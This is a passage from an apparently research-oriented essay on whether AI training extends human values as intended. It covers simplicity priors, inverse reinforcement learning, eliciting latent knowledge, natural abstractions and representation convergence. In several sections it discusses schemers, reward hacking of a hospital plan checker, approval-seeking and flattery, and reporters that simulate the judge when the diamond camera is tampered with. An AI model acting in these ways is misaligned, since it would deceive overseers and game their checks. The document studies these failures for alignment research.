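Here m is the number of training examples and P(f) is the weight that f had before training. If a function with a weight of 2^(−100) fits all 30,000 training comparisons and δ = 0.05, its error on new comparisons is at most about 3.5%. This applies only to new comparisons drawn at random from the same source as the training comparisons, as in the calculation for Boolean functions. The bound therefore gives the three value functions in the worked example nearly the same guarantee about everyday advice, but no guarantee about the desire-editing procedure.

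Belrose and Pope cite evidence that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, across many tasks and architectures. This is some reason for optimism about moderately unfamiliar requests. It is weaker evidence about cases where two rules that agreed throughout training give different answers, as when an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

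Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is any hidden fact about which goal a system has "really" learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't make a frog aim at flies instead of small black dots, since snapping at either feeds it equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than settling what the frogs aim at. They think the same is true of training.

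This may dissolve the puzzle about the frog's mind, but the question about its behavior remains. A frog shown a black dot that isn't a fly either snaps or doesn't. Similarly, a model asked about the desire-editing procedure will give some recommendation, whether or not we say it has goals. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which behavior patterns in the training data gain influence in out-of-distribution situations. Value extrapolation is a special case of that question, and their estimate that scheming has a probability of 0.1% or less doesn't resolve it.

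### The cost of pointing to a concept

If simplicity determines the weights, complex human values seem to be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith gives two reasons to think that the disadvantage may be small. The first is that a complex concept may take up only a tiny share of a model's parameters (another word for weights). Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, which is a millionth of the model.

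The second and more important reason is that a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway, to predict what people write and do. A simplicity argument should therefore count only the extra complexity of making a concept guide behavior once the model has it. Hubinger describes this as a pointer, in effect an instruction to pursue whatever is stored at a certain place. Once a model understands both pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, pursuing wabi-sabi doesn't necessarily take more parameters than pursuing pleasure, even if it is the more complex concept.

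A longer pointer might still use more parameters. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is item 15 and wabi-sabi is item 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and writing the second takes 17. Even if the database held 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to address any of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 of a model's trillion parameters. Carlsmith warns against relying on this picture, but he finds it plausible that the differences in simplicity between goals are very small.

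Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training favors simplicity. If a short pointer helps only because it frees parameters for other work, 50 out of a trillion hardly matter. If training weights functions by 2^(−L), each extra bit halves the odds, and the 13-bit difference between pleasure and wabi-sabi changes them by a factor of about 8,000. The experiments on small networks found a bias of roughly the second kind, but those networks had no stored concepts to point to. Nobody has measured how pointer length affects fine-tuning, and trained models may not contain anything that should be called a pointer.

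Pretraining could shorten the description of reflective endorsement through pointing, which gives the hopeful position some support. Human values could then be complex, as Yudkowsky argues, without that complexity making them hard to learn from feedback.

Pointing could make rater approval as simple a goal as the intended values, or a simpler one. "What she would endorse beforehand if fully informed" seems to combine several concepts, whereas "what raters pick" seems to need fewer. A single concept such as good advice might already include the qualifications, but the result would then depend on what the model's version of that concept implies for the novelist. Carlsmith also considers whether concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals. He notes that this would favor the specified goal and reward alike, since both are prominent. It therefore barely changes the comparison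 between intended values and approval.

Belrose and Pope are suspicious of simplicity arguments in general. If "simple" just means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", then calling a function simple only repeats that it is likely. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about what he calls trivial simplicity. The complaint also applies to optimists who say that intended values are simple for a pretrained model. Their claim is informative only if someone can measure that simplicity without first looking at what training produced.

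Belrose and Pope cite evidence that neural networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer, however, has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. This evidence counts against schemers but not against models that seek rater approval, because those models do the same thing in familiar and unfamiliar cases.

They also doubt that training produces a separate place for a goal, which the pointer picture requires. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for operations and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect the system to pick plans that exploit the second network's errors, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail administrators, however many plans it considers.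 This is reassuring about scheming, but it is also an example of values extending in a way nobody intended, because patients who need surgery wouldn't get it.

### What observations would bear on the premises

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines generalization. Some of the premises above are claims about this process, and experiments can test them.

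| Premise | Status | Relevant observation |
|---|---|---|
| Many value functions fit the feedback | True by logic for all possible functions, empirical for those that training reaches | How often models that agree on covered cases disagree on new ones |
| Few of them extend it as intended | Partly a matter of how we define "intended" | How often trained models' verdicts on new cases fall within the range informed raters accept |
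| Training doesn't favor those few | Empirical | How often repeated training reaches the intended rule when a rival fits equally well |
| The pretrained model already has the intended concept | Empirical | Whether its internal activity tracks what people endorse, including where that differs from what they approve |
| Pointing to the intended values costs no more than pointing to approval | Empirical | Which rule a model follows after feedback that fits both, and how much contrary feedback reverses it |

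The last observation could be used to estimate approval's initial advantage over the intended values. Suppose fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule, and each contrary comparison were twice as probable under the intended values as under approval. If a model began by following approval, and it took about ten such comparisons to bring the two rules level, approval had started with an advantage of about ten bits, or roughly 1,000 to 1. The estimate would be rough because real fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule only approximately. It would also require comparisons on which the two rules disagree and for which the intended answer is known.

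## Formal results on inferring values from behavior and approval

Measuring approval's advantage over the intended values requires cases where somebody already knows the intended answer. One way to get such answers would be to infer people's values from their behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions can produce the same behavior.

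Some of this ambiguity is mild. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for people who choose well apart from random noise. If we know how their environment works and how heavily they discount the future, their behavior determines their reward function up to "shaping". Shaping adds a bonus when someone arrives in a situation and takes it back when they leave, so it changes no decisions. But this result assumes we already know how people's wants lead to their actions.

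### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; NeurIPS 2018) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what she wants, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner p, which represents all her skill, bias and weakness of will, turns any reward function into a policy, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π.

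They also give the observer perfect knowledge of π and of the environment, so the observer would learn nothing from watching her for longer. Even then, her behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs exactly what she does.

Take the would-be novelist from the earlier example. Suppose she watches television every weekday evening and writes on Sundays. The natural reading is that she would rather write but is too tired after work. Three other pairs fit just as well:

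| Pair | Weekday reward (writing / television) | Sunday reward (writing / television) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Higher reward when rested, television when tired |
| Fully rational | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Always the higher reward |
| Perverse | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Always the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Television on weekdays and writing on Sundays, whatever the reward |

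An assistant that adopted the intended reward function would help her write on weekdays. If it adopted the fully rational pair's reward function, it would protect her present schedule, because under that pair she never makes a mistake. The perverse pair's reward function would lead it to reverse her schedule, and the indifferent pair's would give it no reason to do anything.

Both parts of the intended pair can also be reversed, so that writing has a reward of −1 and the planner does whatever the tired novelist would do if her wishes were reversed. The two reversals cancel, so her behavior is the same, but an assistant maximizing this reward function would stop her from writing altogether.

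### What simplicity can and cannot settle

The usual way out of such ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, and their main proof takes two steps. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce π by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. And anyone who has π can build the three odd pairs with a few short operations, such as "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else". Together these steps give, for each odd pair D and every compatible pair (p, R),

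K(D) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the most that these conversions can add. Reversing both parts of a pair also takes only a short program, so K(−p, −R) is within c bits of K(p, R). The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which c is small. This excludes contrived languages, such as one that abbreviates the intended pair to a single symbol.

Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three odd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

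The theorem shows that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair. Suppose the shortest program for the novelist's behavior has 1,000 bits and the conversions add 10. If the intended pair takes 1,200 bits, a prior of 2^(−L) favors an odd pair of 1,010 bits by 2^190 to 1. If the shortest program instead works by running the intended pair, that pair also takes about 1,000 bits, and the prior favors it by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Both cases are consistent with the theorem. The theorem doesn't settle the comparison with the reversed pair either, since a difference of "at most c bits" can still be a large difference in odds.

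Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is much more complex, but they label this a conjecture and call their arguments mostly qualitative. A pair must contain a lot of detail about human bias to distinguish someone's mistakes from their other choices. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and people sometimes change their minds. Thinkers have also spent thousands of years looking for a simple rule for deriving values from behavior, without finding one.

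These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too, and the conjecture depends on the difference in complexity between them. Nobody knows whether behavior comes from something like wants plus characteristic errors. If it does, the shortest program for the behavior already includes the detail about bias. If the brain has no such division, someone has to add the distinction between wants and errors afterwards, and the conjecture looks much stronger.

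### Later work on behavior

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who weigh the near future in ways that can make their plans inconsistent. A "sophisticated" planner foresees her own later temptations and plans around them. If the observer knows that someone plans this way, with a known kind of random noise, her behavior in tasks of limited length determines the reward function up to a version of shaping. Recovering values is therefore hard because the observer doesn't know which irrationality is at work, and not because of irrationality alone.

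*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes which reward functions behavior can distinguish, and considers whether prior knowledge about the true reward function, or a learning method's inductive bias, would change the results. Such knowledge can rule out some candidates, but the analysis stays largely the same. An inductive bias therefore helps only if it separates candidates that behavior cannot distinguish.

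*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the 2018 result as correct, and proposes to supply the missing information by collecting behavior on tasks where researchers know the reward, then training a system to infer rewards from behavior. Such a system could infer that someone who keeps missing a target was trying to hit it. Training examples for the desire-editing procedure are harder to imagine, since somebody would first have to label the right answer.

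### Reporting the truth or simulating the judge

Developers of language models mostly learn what people value from their judgments, not from their everyday behavior. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a parallel problem with judgments. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of these end with the diamond gone and a fake picture on the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that somebody tampered with the camera.

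The developers add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do well:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

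When the person is right, the two answers are identical and have the same training error. They differ when the video misleads the person. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

The choice between intended values and rater approval has the same structure, but the diamond case is easier. The diamond is either in the vault or not, whereas it may be unclear what the novelist would endorse on reflection. Christiano and colleagues set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values.

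One proposal is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world and draw conclusions, while a translator only has to match human concepts with parts of the predictor. Since both make the same training errors, the penalty would select the translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends on how people think, so it stays about the same as the predictor grows, while the translator can keep growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 50,000 bits. The translator might take 5,000 bits if the predictor represents diamonds and robbers, but 80,000 if the predictor represents only atoms, because the translator must then work out from their positions what counts as a diamond. The penalty favors the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

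Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their version of this example, in which a predictor works with low-level physics, isn't particularly realistic. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely, so the counterexample shows that a complexity penalty can fail, but not that it usually does. A penalty on computing time has similar problems, although they consider it more promising. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

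Language models pose a further problem for the complexity penalty, which is appealing only if the simulator has to build a model of human judgment from scratch. A model pretrained on human writing already has much of one. By the pointer argument, using "what a person would say here" might then add as little complexity as using "what is true here", or less.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions. One group of entries tried to detect human simulators by testing how useful they were for predicting people. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator could evade detection if its workings were too scrambled to help with such predictions.

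### A theorem about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the diamond problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, and a system "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible on its objective however its environment shifts. In one of their examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts, and is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

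They prove two results about such a judge. First, if the judge makes mistakes in training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the judge, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than honesty. Raters who reliably prefer flattery would be an example. Second, if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that favors no robustly capable system over another may produce one that simulates the judge instead of an honest one.

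The second result covers only training methods that look at behavior alone and have no preference among equally capable systems, so it doesn't apply to a method with a strong inductive bias toward honest answers. For the methods it covers, the theorem rules out certainty of avoiding the simulator but doesn't give a probability of ending up with it. It leaves open whether real training has a helpful preference. The first result is harder to avoid, though real systems optimize imperfectly and may not learn a judge's rarer mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out the mismatch behind the large-predictor counterexample.

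Looking inside a system can provide evidence about its values that its behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win. She wants the money if she calls because her decision procedure estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and she wants to flatter Bob if she calls because it predicts from his confident manner that she will lose. But this inference works only if we know what the parts of her decision procedure represent.

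In similar work on language models, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could still usually recover the correct answer. The researchers could check this because they knew the correct answers, but nobody knows them for the contested cases of value extrapolation.

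### What human text adds

The main reply to all these results is that a language model's prior depends on more than simplicity. It also reflects the model's training text, in which people constantly write about why they did things, what they regret and what they meant to do. The novelist tells a friend that she was again too tired to write, and the friend suggests getting up earlier. A model would predict this conversation more easily if it assumed that she wants to write but falls short than if it assumed that she wants to do exactly what she does.

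The proof still holds if every program may call a pretrained model, so the odd pairs are still within c bits of the simplest. But the conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex becomes less plausible, because the model has already learned a great deal about human wants and errors. Pretraining could therefore remove a large disadvantage for the intended pair, but the odd pairs may still be about as simple.

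*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related case for optimism. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. The same reasoning can extend to outcomes nobody has faced. People would object to an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy things they are known to care about. This works well for values that serve other values, but less well for values held for their own sake, as a novelist's desire to write may be. It also relies on an assumption about the planner, that people choose means suited to their ends.

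Someone who accepts the 2018 result can answer that writing is behavior too. The policy π already includes everything the novelist would write, so an observer who knows π learns nothing new from her complaint about being tired. In the fully rational pair, she gets a reward of 1 for complaining. Her words count as evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people are often right about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They hold that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

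Pretraining can teach a model what these assumptions are, which is a substantial part of what was missing, because the model has to predict the judgments that follow from them. But this gives the model only knowledge of how people attribute wants to one another. Later training still has to make it rely on that knowledge when it gives advice. The diamond problem returns here, since the model could report what the novelist wants or what a typical reader would say she wants. The assumptions in the text also conflict. Some writers treat contentment after the desire-editing procedure as proof that the procedure was right, and others treat it as part of the damage.

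*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use this knowledge directly. Developers would train a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, with each judgment labeled by its evaluator's quality. They could then ask for answers suited to an ideal evaluator, even though nobody could provide one for training. If the method works, the model would not have to copy its actual judges' mistakes. Its advice to the novelist would then depend on whether the ideal evaluator, as the model represents it, asks her before or after the procedure.

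## Natural abstractions and the convergence of learned representations

Asking a model for answers suited to an ideal evaluator works only if the model's concept of such an evaluator resembles the developers'. More generally, feedback can select an intended concept only if the model has that concept. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same concepts. This gives a reason to expect that models will have the concepts developers intend.

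### From trees to values

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth uses trees to explain why a learner with limited memory would store summaries instead of details. A forest has far too many molecules for anyone to track, but random motion in the air wipes out the effect of a molecule's exact position long before it could reach someone across a field. Only a short summary still matters at that distance, such as where the tree stands and how tall it is, so a learner that has to predict distant events does well to store just that. Networks trained only for prediction do contain single neurons, or simple combinations of neurons, that respond to trees.

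Wentworth then extends the argument to people. A tree is a jumble, but it still has a natural summary in the useful concept "tree". He expects "human" to work the same way, even though evolution left humans with a jumble of rules of thumb. Values would be one component of the concept, much as branching patterns are a component of "tree".

In the last step, feedback would attach the network's behavior to the representation of values it already has. Wentworth thinks most of the objectives developers use would fail at this, but that developers might find a suitable one by trial and error. He thinks the most likely failure is that training optimizes a system to look as if it works, because trial and error also rewards systems that only appear to work.

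He put the overall chance of success at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run. He still thought the path was worth describing because success would be unusually valuable. A system with a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors, whereas small errors in an approximate model might grow with each generation.

Wentworth gave a 70% estimate that networks trained for prediction would represent human values simply. When a later summary repeated this figure, he replied that he had meant the inputs to human values, the things people care about. By then he had raised his estimate for those to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves, mainly because they can differ greatly between distant cultures. The 2020 essay does not draw this distinction, which matters because novels, free evenings and contentment could be natural abstractions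 even if the way a particular woman weighs them against one another is not.

### What makes a summary natural

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since given the idea a mathematical form. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, a latent Λ is natural for a set of observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

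- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Insensitivity:** we can recover Λ equally well when any one observation is missing, so P(Λ | all the observations) = P(Λ | all except Xᵢ) for every i.

For example, a coin with an unknown bias might land heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the first condition. To check the second, we can leave out one flip. The estimated chance of heads moves from 0.600 to 0.5996 if that flip was a head, or to 0.6006 if it was a tail. Both changes are much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty of about 0.015, so we can estimate the bias almost as well without that flip.

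The bias is natural because it is slightly vague. The exact share of heads looks almost the same, but it fails both conditions. If we know that exactly 600 of the 1,000 flips were heads and we have seen 599 heads in 999 flips, we know that the last flip was a head. So the flips are not independent given the exact share, and leaving one out loses information about that share.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces insensitivity with a stricter condition called redundancy, under which each observation must determine the latent on its own. A single coin flip can't determine the coin's bias, so the bias doesn't meet this condition. Temperature can meet it, because a thermometer in any large enough patch of a gas at equilibrium gives the same reading.

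The stricter condition allows a theorem about translation between latents. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two patches of gas, but each explains the connection between the patches with a different latent. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers. Bob's latent might be the complete state of the first patch, which is legitimate because the patches are trivially independent once we know everything about one of them. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from the first patch alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second alone, which is the redundancy condition.

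The converse also holds. If each patch reveals Alice's latent, then the patches share that information, and Bob's latent must contain all the information the patches share. So Alice gets her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural, and she gets it approximately when her latent is approximately natural. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions and divide the world into the same patches. It doesn't show that a natural latent exists, and many systems have none.

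We can apply the conditions to the would-be novelist. Her bookshelf, her Sundays and her remarks to friends all suggest that she wants to write, and we would still conclude this if we lost any one of these clues. Independence is harder to achieve because tiredness also links her weekday evenings to her complaints, so the latent would have to cover tiredness as well. Even a perfect latent for her ordinary life might not settle whether she should accept the desire-editing procedure, because her bookshelf may show that she wants to write without showing whether she wants to keep that desire.

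### Rival summaries

Rater approval also passes this test. Removing one comparison from 30,000 barely changes an estimate of what raters like, because every comparison carries some information about their tastes, just as every flip carries some about the coin. Approval therefore seems at least as natural a summary of the feedback as the values behind it, and the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer the values.

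Wentworth answered that the data might be too noisy for a network to learn how people had produced them. But noise in individual ratings averages out as more ratings are collected. If raters favor flattery only slightly, the tendency may be hidden in a small dataset but will show up in a large one. His argument would then no longer apply once enough feedback of the same kind had been collected.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) review the theory in detail in *Natural Abstractions*. They mention Charlie Steiner's related worry that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment. They also point out that no theorem shows that natural abstractions are separate from one another. Every patch of a spinning gear carries information about the gear's speed and temperature, and so also about any weighted mixture of the two. The mathematics doesn't exclude these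 mixtures. By analogy, it wouldn't exclude a value function that gives 70% weight to considered endorsement and 30% to applause.

Their other criticisms concern the theory's foundations. Which information counts as redundant depends on how we describe a system. Suppose two particles are a centimeter apart, and their midpoint is ten centimeters either to the left or to the right of a mark. If we describe the system by the particles' positions, it has redundant information, because we can tell which side the pair is on from either position. It has none if we use the midpoint and separation instead, because only the midpoint shows the side, and physicists use both descriptions. The theory also measures only whether information is present, not how hard it is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it.

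Chan and colleagues also noted that many of the results held only in infinite limits. A gear's speed matters across a room but has no detectable effect in another galaxy, so a summary of what survives at infinite distance would omit it. The 2025 theorem resolves much of this objection because it works with two finite observations and tolerates approximation. It still assumes an agreed division into parts and does not account for how hard the latents are to extract. It also does not show that training leads networks to natural latents, a gap Chan and colleagues had listed in 2023. They thought experiments would settle that question better, and complained that the project had produced no major ones nearly two years after its announcement.

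### Measuring convergence between models

Other researchers have since run large comparisons of trained networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one per layer, which are its representations of the input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike. Their most striking evidence came from comparing networks that process images with networks that process text. As both get larger, they increasingly agree on how close together items are in their representations. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

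Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. They found two ways in which size alone raises the scores. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, and on many measures two unrelated sets of long lists look somewhat similar by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so the number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,024 for two 32-layer models.

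To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Only similarity well above the shuffled level counted. They then checked how closely each measure of similarity still followed the language models' capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After |
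|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Which ten items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The neighbor measure holds up because chance has little effect on it. Two unrelated models, however large, would share only about 1% of their neighbors (10 in 1,023) by chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbors. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern.

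This narrower conclusion is also disputed. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), another group found that the agreement on neighbors collapses in larger test sets and inferred that models share only coarse structure. The paper attributes the collapse at least partly to the method, because using a fixed number of neighbors makes the test far stricter as the set grows. The ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a set of 1,000, but the closest 0.001% of a set of a million. The choice of test items also matters in other ways. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment, because a representation depends on the data as well as the network. It also notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

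*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) casts doubt on whether learning produces the similarity. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, average CKA similarity fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared text, and reports that models with similar representations still reason differently. CKA is one of the overall measures that did badly in the corrected analysis, so these figures don't refute convergence on neighbors, but they do show that a high similarity score isn't by itself evidence that two networks have learned the same things.

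### Comparing models with people

Two models could agree with each other and still divide up the world differently from people. Researchers can check this by showing people three things, asking which is the odd one out, and seeing whether the model places the other two closest together. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Researchers can also compare models with recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third view of the same reality that images and text depict. It argues that if Huh and colleagues are right, larger models, models trained on a wider range of tasks, and models that handle several kinds of input should match brain data better.

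Most such tests use objects, such as cats, trucks and violins. A test closer to the question here would use psychotherapy, brainwashing, and the procedure that edits a person's desires. Someone who groups the procedure with psychotherapy will probably recommend it to the novelist, unlike someone who groups it with brainwashing. How a model groups these items could therefore reveal something about how it would extend its values. But we could not infer that grouping from the model's agreement with people about objects, especially as people themselves may disagree about the procedure.

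An image and its caption give matching evidence about an object because both depend on that object. But a photograph of a surgeon and one of an attacker may both show a hand with a knife. The attack is wrong because the victim doesn't consent and the attacker intends harm, which the picture may not show. So a vision model provides little independent check on a language model's moral concepts. Two language models may agree about these concepts only because they learned from much the same text.

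Even complete agreement on distances would not determine which actions a model pursues. Suppose one of the numbers in a model's representation places actions on a scale from bad to good. If we reverse that scale, every distance stays the same. Cruelty is still close to torture and far from kindness, but a model that pursued actions that score high on the scale would now pursue cruelty. The reversed reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is another form of the same problem.

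*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't settle what those structures represent, just as a frog's snapping doesn't settle whether it is after flies or black dots. A number that rises with good actions might stand for "good" or for "what people call good". The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task. This would suit values better than comparing structures, since values concern what to do. But *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have studied convergence mainly in static images and text, and have hardly begun to study it in models that predict the results of actions.

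The findings still give some support to the hopeful position. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which is possible only if the child has already narrowed down the likely meanings. If a language model divides moral life into roughly the same concepts as its developers do, a few examples could likewise indicate which concept they mean. Chan and colleagues add that shared concepts would make it easier to interpret a network's internals even if values were not natural abstractions.

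### Innate rewards

Another objection is that people's values don't come from concepts. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) and the discussion around it that human kindness and sociability depend on an innate reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the view of the brain behind this argument. Some parts of the brain, such as the neocortex, do most of the learning. Other parts, whose wiring changes much less over a lifetime, send signals that control what the learning parts learn from and when.

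Byrnes compares a child to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Its reward function gives only 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but the judgments of chess positions it learns from this contain millions of bits of detail. Swapping the 1 and the −1 would make the same program learn to lose skillfully. Byrnes guesses that the human reward function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits. He thinks a newborn with a different reward function would grow up with wildly different preferences. A system trained on text doesn't have the human reward function, and nobody knows how to write it down.

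One critic replied that such a short function should be easy to learn or approximate. The critic also called swapping wins for losses an extreme case, since many smaller changes might leave a person's values mostly intact. Byrnes wasn't persuaded by the first objection, because a short function doesn't help until someone finds it. The point about smaller changes is harder to dismiss, and the chess example doesn't address it.

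*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) instead proposes that the values people talk about are mostly concepts in language, which the cortex learns without rewards, largely by absorbing what others say. Innate rewards then connect these concepts to behavior. If so, a language model can learn the concepts as people do, and fine-tuning would only have to connect them to behavior. The essay warns that its claims go well beyond current science and are almost certainly wrong in many respects.

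Byrnes's account of language models narrows the disagreement. In *Foom & Doom 2* he writes that a language model almost always produces an output because a human would produce it in similar circumstances. Pretraining turns each observed letter directly into a tendency to write that letter, whereas a person who watches someone act doesn't automatically copy them. A brain-like system would instead act on plans that appeal to it because of past and present rewards. So a language model can reproduce the effects of human rewards without having such rewards itself, because the people who wrote its training text had them.

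This may be enough for familiar cases. But the novelist might feel dread while reading the consent form for the procedure, and that dread might change her mind about what matters to her. A model has to predict the dread from what other people have written about comparable losses, and for a truly new technology there may be little relevant writing. *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI*, a later essay in the same debate, grants that language models have deep and wide knowledge. A reader responded that, in that case, what the models lack is the ability to keep learning indefinitely, as people do. If developers add that ability through reinforcement learning, they will have to decide what to reward in situations where a person would have been guided by a feeling.

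## Models with equal scores that behave differently on new inputs

Even if models share most human concepts, feedback could train different models to act on different concepts. Researchers can check how often training leads to different results by repeating it many times and changing only the seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They first confirm that the trained models score alike on test examples from the same source as the training data, then compare the models' answers on other kinds of input. If the answers differ, the training data and inductive bias together did not determine them. Such disagreement is evidence for the counting argument's first premise.

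### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. The paper distinguishes this from a flaw in the data, such as the ink that surgeons had drawn around skin lesions doctors thought were cancerous, which one classifier relied on. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model had to use it to get the highest score. We would therefore expect every retrained copy to have the same fault, whereas an underspecified procedure produces copies with different faults. Raters who reliably reward flattery create the same kind of flaw as the ink, while feedback about sleep leaves the desire-editing procedure underspecified.

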